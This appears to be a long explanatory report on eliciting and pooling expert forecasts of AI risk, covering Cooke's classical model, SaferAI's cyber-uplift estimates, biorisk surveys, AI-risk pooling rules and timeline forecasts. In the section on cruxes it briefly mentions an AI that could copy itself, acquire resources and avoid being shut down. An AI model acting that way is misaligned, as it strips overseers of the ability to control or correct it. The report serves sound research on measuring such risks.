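The mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model* measures which experts deserve more trust, which Delphi, SHELF and IDEA don't do. It includes *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of being above. The low and high values form a 90% range.

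If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. Suppose that on ten seed questions, two true answers fall below the range, three between its lower end and the median, three between the median and its upper end, and two above it.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share, p | Actual share, s | s × ln(s/p) |
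|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.277 |
| Lower end to median | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| Median to upper end | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| Above the range | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.277 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **0.311** |

The total measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones, and it would be 0 if they matched exactly. Cooke multiplies it by twice the number of questions:

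2 × 10 × 0.311 = 6.22

For a well-calibrated expert, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. The *calibration score* is the probability of a value of 6.22 or more under this distribution, which is about 0.10. So by this approximation, a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten. This score doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the expert is well calibrated.

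An expert who misses only once, with the other nine answers split four and five around the median, scores about 0.68. One who misses six times, three on each side, with the other four answers evenly split, scores about 0.002. Someone who misses 8 of 20 in the same pattern as our expert scores only 0.006, because that pattern is stronger evidence of overconfidence over 20 questions than over ten.

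The score of 0.10 is rather lenient, since a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more of ten questions only about 1.3% of the time. But Cooke's score tests all four shares together, not just misses, and the chi-squared approximation is inexact for so few questions.

Experts could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also calculates an *information score*, which is higher when an expert concentrates their probability in a smaller range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers can give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If one expert has a calibration of 0.68 and an information score of 1, and another has 0.10 and 1.5, they get 82% and 18% of the weight. Calibration usually dominates because it can vary a thousandfold between experts, whereas information scores tend to be similar.

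### Does weighting by performance help?

Weights will do well on the seed questions that determined them, so a fair test has to use other questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights had no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test was biased against his method, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight for the test on that question.

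In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for many different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good.

However, Colson and Cooke judged the results by calibration times information, the same product that Cooke's method uses to set the weights. On the questions left out, the performance-weighted panels had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones but about twice the information score, so they won because they were more precise. That trade may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but a regulator who wants to avoid ruling out a disaster might prefer the equally weighted panels' wider ranges.

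It is also hard to find seed questions about AI that resemble the real one. A question about last year's ransomware payments tests knowledge of ransomware, not the ability to predict what criminals could do with a better model. Good seeds would be questions about the results of experiments in progress or incident figures due in a few months. SaferAI's cyber study weighted its nine experts equally rather than by performance.

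### From a benchmark score to a risk

Developers set most of their capability thresholds by what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability is only a source of risk, and that a risk estimate must also give the likelihood and size of the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies' thresholds are hard to compare because some refer to harm and others to capabilities. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refer to abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

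SaferAI's method connects the two kinds of threshold in six steps.

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI chose nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the steps an attack must complete, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using incident records and an expert reviewer.
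4. Choose a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. This change is the *uplift*.
6. Pick an expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculate the harm. Repeat this many times to get a distribution.

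The expected harm per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the annual total is $100 million. If AI doubles the chance of success, the total doubles to $200 million. If it also doubles the number of attempts, the total doubles again to $400 million. A regulator who looked only at whether AI makes attacks more skilful would miss the second doubling and estimate $200 million instead of $400 million.

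Estimating a full scenario takes a lot of work. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, and then revise them. To save time, the organisers skipped any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI.

### One estimate in full

In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step, in which a criminal group has tricked an employee of a large American company with a phishing message and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. The experts estimated what that chance would be if the group had an AI model whose hardest solvable task was a given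 puzzle from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

The experts met online for two hours in two separate groups. For each of five puzzles, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The table shows the revised estimates for four of the puzzles from the five experts who answered all four. The averages are calculated from these estimates.

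| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |

Murray and Papadatos's group concluded that models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

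The discussion clearly helped at least once. One expert, who isn't in the table, lowered their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. But the discussion also seems to have increased the disagreement between the two groups. Group A came to believe that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles proves little. On the hardest puzzle in the table, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points after the discussion. With so few people, we can't tell whether the groups would have disagreed anyway. Organisers could find out by swapping some members between groups halfway through.

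The disagreement can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a regulator required safeguards once this step had a 40% chance of success. A model that solves Network Tools would need them according to Group A's average, but none of these four puzzles would be enough to require them according to Group B's.

The average also falls slightly between the second and third puzzles, which shouldn't happen if a model that solves a harder puzzle can also solve the easier ones. Two experts lowered their estimates, and one explained that the third puzzle was more tedious than creative. They seem to have judged how useful the puzzle was to a criminal rather than what else such a model could do. But some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty made them feel they should keep raising their answers.

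In the later study of nine scenarios, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions. The method also does not account for easier attacks probably attracting more attackers, which would make total harm grow faster than the model predicts.

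### Biological risk and the virology test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied an AI capability threshold for biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

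Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A company that had planned its safeguards around the experts' dates would have been at least five years late.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Regulators may find this comparison more useful than either figure alone, because the same experts made both estimates under the same assumptions.

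When o3 matched the virologists, a coherent forecaster who had learned nothing else should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%. Later evidence suggests that forecasters in general did not. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the respondents' median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. This is a good reason to doubt that people's answers to "what if AI passes this test?" predict what they will think when it does, though it doesn't prove inconsistency, because the panels and the definitions of an outbreak were different.

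Parry and Williams's group also asked for forecasts of an experiment that was already under way. The non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, with 16%.

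One panel underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, and another overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The second error is more worrying for anyone who sets a threshold by a written test, because it concerns the step from passing the test to causing real harm. After learning the result, the forecasters reduced their median for an outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a future trial found a larger effect, where 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

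These questions also worked as seed questions. The 15 people who did best on 12 of them had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they knew the results, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. This might be a reason to prefer the lower figure, although knowing how novices perform in a laboratory is only part of knowing whether somebody will cause an epidemic.

### Why biological estimates have less to rest on

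Cyberattacks happen constantly, so their baseline comes largely from counting. According to Anterola and colleagues, Americans filed 859,532 complaints with the FBI in 2024, reporting $16.6 billion in losses. The total is still very uncertain. One estimate puts worldwide damage, including spending on defence, at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But if AI doubled the number of successful attacks, the increase would probably appear in the records within a year or two.

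Nobody can check the biological estimates this way. The chance of going 50 years without a human-caused epidemic of this size would be 86% if the risk were 0.3% a year, and 47% if it were 1.5%. The likelihood ratio is less than 2, so such a record would barely help to choose between the experts' two figures. People also disagree on how many such epidemics there have been, because the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

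Biologists also can't freely test or publish the most dangerous steps, so the evidence comes from safer substitutes like Active Site's. Anterola and colleagues used the same kind of risk model for cyber and biological threats. They could calculate an illustrative threshold for cyber, but judged the biological evidence too thin to support one.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering students who can make a virus as complex as influenza. This sixfold increase is similar to the fivefold increase in the expert survey, but the calculation also relies partly on expert judgement, so it does not independently confirm the survey.

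### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Delphi can also compare many risks at once. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons, the experts estimated the likelihood of different levels of harm by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After each round, the experts could see one another's ratings and reasons and change their own.

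The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as usual. In the published ranking of the five most severe risks, AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%. Assuming practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

Eighteen risks at 10% or more add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. Adding probabilities works only if no two of the events can happen together, and these risks overlap. If competing companies rush out a model with dangerous capabilities and someone uses it to make a biological weapon, one catastrophe counts under three headings. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, we could multiply the chances of avoiding each one and get an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But they aren't independent,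 because the same careless company or weak regulator could cause several of them. From the separate figures, we can conclude only that the experts' average probability of some AI catastrophe should be at least as high as their highest figure for a single risk. To learn more, Saeri and Graham's group would have had to ask the experts directly for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

The word "catastrophic" also covers very different harms. If cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year and losses can accumulate over five years, AI would need to cause only about 4% of that damage to reach $100 billion. Few people would compare that loss, though serious, to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. They also describe the figures as averages of what the panel believes,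 not measured frequencies. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because an overly broad definition of catastrophe would raise many percentages together.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts are scarce and slow, so SaferAI also tried using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a panel. It asked the model to imitate five different cybersecurity experts, such as one who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each estimate, the model had to analyse the benchmark task, propose a range, look for over- or underconfidence, and answer. A second round made little difference, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert then checked all the estimates of uplift for implausible values.

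On the ransomware scenario that human experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model was also more likely to give a lower risk for a harder task, and its five imitation experts disagreed less than the real ones.

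The model did better on tests of consistency. When Murray and colleagues gave it the same AI systems' scores on two cyber benchmarks, its estimates of uplift from the two differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. In SaferAI's tests, the model's reasoning was close to that of the more sceptical of the two human groups, so a study that used only the model would have missed the main disagreement among the experts.

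In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (November 2026) asked 241 models the general extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

The models' agreement doesn't make 10% more credible. They learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements. Adding the models to a panel of researchers would count the researchers' opinions twice. If each pair of models had errors with a correlation of 0.5, an average of all 241 would be about as accurate as an average of two independent models.

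Some differences between models are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. Perhaps they know more about what AI can do. They may also have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI, or their developers may have trained them differently. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

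Agreement with human experts is a weak test of a model when nobody knows whether the humans are right. A better test would give models and people the same seed questions, with answers that became known only after the models' training ended. The laboratory trial could have supplied such a question for models trained before its results came out. Until a model has done well on many such questions, organisers can use it to find ambiguous wording, suggest arguments the panel has missed, and draft estimates for people to criticise, but they shouldn't count it as another expert.

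## Combining experts who disagree

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, seven people gave a probability of exactly 0 to human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Among the others, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. A government that asked these people for advice would probably want a single number. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called *pooling*, and the result can depend more on the pooling rule than on which experts are asked.

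### Five experts and three rules

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 10.2% and their median is 1%. Another common rule is the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

(0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 0.667)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0038

This converts back to a probability of 0.37%. So the mean is 27 times the geometric mean, although both use the same five answers. Dropping any one expert changes the result by at most a factor of eight under either rule.

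| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five answers | 10.2% | 1% | 0.37% |
| The lowest answer is 0.1% instead of 0.0001% | 10.2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| The lowest answer is 0 | 10.2% | 1% | 0% |
| The highest answer is 90% instead of 40% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.63% |

The mean makes sense if you think one of the experts is right and have no idea which. Each then has a 20% chance of being right, so the expert who said 40% adds 8 percentage points to the mean.

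The geometric mean makes sense if all five experts are estimating the same thing and their errors multiply the odds, for example if one expert's odds are ten times too high and another's are ten times too low. It also requires the experts to mean their small numbers literally, which is doubtful because many people can't tell 0.1% from 0.0001%. Changing one expert's answer from 0.0001% to 0.1% would roughly quadruple the result here.

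The median uses only the order of the answers, so nobody can shift it by exaggerating. It works well if most experts are roughly right and the others err in both directions.

The rules also behave differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose all five experts learn something that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. If we update the mean of their forecasts, 10.2%, we get 53%. If each expert updates first and we then take the mean, we get 30%. The order makes no difference with the geometric mean, which gives 3.6%, or the median, which gives 9.2%.

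Someone who uses the mean can explain the gap. If one of the five experts is right, evidence of a coming catastrophe is also evidence that the one who said 40% is right, so that expert should now get more than 20% of the weight. Updating the pooled figure raises that expert's weight automatically, but averaging the updated answers equally keeps it at 20%.

Pooling with the geometric mean can change an event's probability when we divide the event into parts. Suppose two experts both give AI catastrophe 20%. One divides this into 19% for deliberate misuse and 1% for loss of control, and the other does the reverse. If we take the geometric mean for each of these two outcomes and for no catastrophe, then rescale the results to add up to 100%, the total for catastrophe falls to 9.8%. With the arithmetic mean, it stays at 20%. Medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a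 different one of three outcomes and 10% to the other two, every median is 10%, so the total is 30%.

The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, with three or more outcomes, no pooling rule can avoid both the updating problem and the dividing problem unless it always copies the same expert. Anyone who pools forecasts therefore has to choose which problem to accept.

### Which rule has forecast better

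The geometric mean has a good record on questions that have resolved, especially after an adjustment called *extremizing*, which moves the pooled figure further from 50%. Five people who each reach 70% from different evidence have reason, together, to be more confident than 70%. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 69 geopolitical questions answered by more than 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several standard methods, including the mean. The geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the median and the mean in a later comparison on about 900 resolved Metaculus questions, even without extremizing.

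The mean is safer when some forecasters are badly overconfident, because one person who says 0.0001% can't pull the combined forecast close to zero. It is also hard to beat by giving forecasters different weights. Robert Clemen concluded in a 1989 review that simple averages often do as well as elaborate combinations, though most of the studies he covered combined estimates of quantities rather than probabilities.

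This record is weak evidence about which rule to use for AI extinction, because most tournament questions get forecasts far from zero, and the rules barely differ on those. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the mean and median are 70% and the geometric mean of odds is 71%. The rules differ more for tiny probabilities, but we have few results for those. Fifty independent questions with forecasts like our five experts' would nearly settle which rule is better, since the mean implies about five events and the geometric mean of odds implies most likely none, but nobody has fifty such questions about AI catastrophe.

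Extremizing is even riskier. It helps when forecasters have different information, but people who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, a typical adjustment for tournament questions, would cut our 0.37% to 0.02%.

### Pooling AI researchers' answers

The choice of rule affects the best-known figures about AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers' December 2024 answers about the probability of extinction or a similar loss of human power had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure.

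For timelines, AI Impacts fits gamma curves to the researchers' answers and averages the curves. Tom Adamczewski changed both the curves and the averaging when he reanalyzed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts.

Adamczewski found that the gamma curve often misses one of a researcher's three points. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times higher than the researcher's. He replaced these curves with ones that pass through every point. To his surprise, this hardly changed the pooled dates, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

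The pooling rule had a much larger effect. Averaging years instead of probabilities failed because a few researchers gave enormous numbers. The median answer for when full automation of labour (FAOL) would reach a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because many people answered 0% or 100%.

A common fix is to replace extreme answers with a less extreme limit, but the limit then largely determines the result. If we raise every answer below 1% to 1%, the geometric mean for our five experts rises from 0.37% to 3.6%. With a limit of 10%, it is 13.7%, which is higher than the ordinary mean of the original answers.

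That left the mean and the median of the probabilities, which differ a lot because the answers are so lopsided. Among researchers asked for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the mean answer was 24.7% and the median was 10%. For dates around 2100, the fitted curves cluster near 0% and near 100%, so hardly any researcher's forecast is close to a pooled figure in the middle.

Adamczewski also merged the FAOL answers with those about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), giving both questions equal weight. His preferred version reaches 50% in 2073.

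| Version of the 2023 results | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published FAOL date was 2116, slightly later than the 2110 in his table.)

The last row changes several things at once, but we can partly separate their effects. Merging two curves by averaging them always gives an 80% date between the two original ones. Here the merged date of 2103 is earlier than both, so the median must be responsible. For every milestone he examined, Adamczewski found that the median gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the researchers as a group look more certain. He had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

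He merged the questions because people otherwise quote whichever date suits them, usually the one for HLMI. He also pointed out that AI Impacts already merges its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. But 2073 isn't a forecast of either event, and it hides the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which shows how unsettled these opinions are better than any single date does. His recommendation to publish the range of answers is easier to accept. In the merged results, a quarter of researchers give less than a 1% chance by 2048 and a quarter give more than 60%.

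### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* used the geometric mean to argue for a low probability of AI catastrophe. It competed for a prize from the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had offered money to anyone who persuaded it to change its own estimates.

The essay started from a chain of steps like Carlsmith's. Its author collected people's probabilities for each step, picked one answer per step at random, and multiplied them. Repeating this many times produced a large set of synthetic forecasts. The risk was below 1% in about a third of them and above 35% in 7.6%. The geometric mean of odds across the forecasts was 1.6%, which the author presented as the community's best guess. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%, close to what the Future Fund's own figures implied. Whether the essay gave the fund a reason to change its estimate therefore depended largely on which mean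 was right.

The essay used the geometric mean of odds, but a critic's objection applied to the geometric mean of probabilities. In the critic's example, you flip a fair coin to choose between two others, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chosen coin has a 50% chance of heads overall. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives the correct 50% here, and the essay's author changed the text to make clear which mean it used.

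The critic then offered a better example. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Over many such bets, you would win 25% of the time and gain an average of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, so you would refuse a profitable bet.

I think the objection is correct if the synthetic forecasts represent worlds we might live in, which is how the essay interpreted them. Someone unsure which world is real should bet using the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining several people's opinions about one step. The critic accepted this use, and proposed pooling opinions about each step geometrically but taking an arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. In the five-expert example, we would still have to decide whether the answers are noisy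 estimates of one risk or rival accounts of the world, and we can't determine that from the answers alone.

The essay's author replied that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution. If most of the danger is in a few high-risk worlds, a funder might want to find out whether we live in one. The critic answered that a 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Both descriptions can fit the same situation, even though they seem to call for different actions. They become useful only when the funder knows how the worlds differ and which of those differences a grant could change.

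### The tournament that changed few minds

All of these rules average away disagreement. It might be better to find out why people disagree and try to resolve it, which was one purpose of the XPT.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes 169 forecasters working through four stages over four months. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of either experts or superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so everyone had a reason to argue well and to listen.

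The experts and superforecasters did not change each other's minds much about AI. At the end, the experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%).

Different timelines explain only a small part of this gap. The XPT also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 20.5% by 2050 and the experts' was 45.5%, but by 2100 the figures were 75% and 85%. Dividing each group's extinction risk by its probability of AGI by 2100 gives roughly 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.5% for experts, which is still a sevenfold difference. No more than 15 experts answered the AGI question, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the groups disagree mainly about what happens after AGI arrives.

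Perhaps the participants did not discuss this question thoroughly because they had too many others. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them concentrate on AI risk for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

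The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% probability to a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many sceptics therefore did not think advanced AI was harmless, but they expected change to be slower, thought people would have time to respond, and wanted very strong evidence before predicting something without precedent.

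The organisers also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best one they found for the near future was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the worried group somewhat. But the answer would probably close only a small part of the gap between them.

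Resolving a crux can bring two experts closer by one measure and move them further apart by another. In an invented example, Grace gives catastrophe a 20% probability, and would move to 30% after a yes and 5% after a no. Henry gives it 0.1%, and would move to 0.9% or 0.01%. After a yes, the ratio of Grace's figure to Henry's falls from 200 to 33, but the difference between them grows from 20 percentage points to 29. After a no, the difference shrinks to 5 points, but the ratio rises to 500.

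Pooling forecasts from people this divided gives fragile results. If all 22 participants had given their own group's median, adding one sceptic would make the overall median 0.12%, while adding one worried participant instead would make it 20%. The mean would stay near 10% in both cases and the geometric mean of odds near 1.7%, but no participant would have given either number.

It is therefore better to publish the two groups' figures separately, with their reasons. A government may still need one number to compare costs and benefits. It then has to decide how likely each group is to be right and average their figures using those probabilities as weights. If it gives the worried group a 10% chance of being right, the combined risk is about 2.1%. Readers can dispute the 10%, which they couldn't do if the weight depended only on how many people from each side came to the meeting.

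### Timelines in late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people also vary widely between groups. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of LEAP experts imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other extreme, with much earlier forecasts.

That group's forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

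On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

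In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The speed-up is a reason to expect faster progress but also to trust the model less, and the group had not yet worked out why the model failed. The group's other methods mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods extrapolate from the same few measurements at one company, so their results are not independent.

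Other observers disagree about how far to revise their forecasts. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people are only now reacting to evidence they should have accepted months ago. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like these rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

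Metaculus falls between these groups and LEAP. Its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI companies expect to hand all AI research and development over to AI between 2027 and 2028.

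| Group and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task, or every occupation | 50% by 2042, or by 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by about 2057 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2033 |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 50% by 2033 (median answer) |
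| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Definitions and who is asked

Some of this spread comes from definitions. The same population of AI researchers gave dates 56 years apart depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. The AI Futures Project's milestone excludes physical work, while the safety leaders' includes it. LEAP also requires a panel to recognise AGI, which could add years.

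But how much a definition changes a forecast depends on what the forecaster expects AI to do. Members of the AI Futures Project think AI researchers will quickly build better AI, so one milestone should follow another within months or a few years. One of the safety leaders wrote that leaving physical jobs out of the definition would bring their dates forward by only one to three years. Somebody who doubts that AI can speed up its own development will expect much longer gaps between the same milestones.

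Selection probably explains more of the difference between the safety leaders and the AI researchers. The 59 leaders answered before an invitation-only summit on existential risk, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. People who think AI is dangerous and close are more likely to work on the problem and be invited. The leaders' definition of AGI closely resembles FAOL, including the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. But their median date was 2033, compared with the researchers' 2098 for FAOL.

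The two questions still differ in important ways. "Over 90% of jobs" leaves out the hardest occupations, and the researchers had to think about specific occupations before answering. They also answered 14 months earlier. But the middle half of the leaders' answers ran only from 2031 to 2036, so I doubt that changing 90% to 100% would move most of them past 2050.

Broader groups give more similar answers to the same question. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement describes a 2026 study led by Ezra Karger that showed the same three scenarios to economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters expected somewhat slower progress than AI experts did, but the groups' answers were fairly similar, and people within each group disagreed a great deal. So whether the organisers found people through their profession or through their concern about AI may matter more than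 whether those people are called "experts" or "superforecasters".

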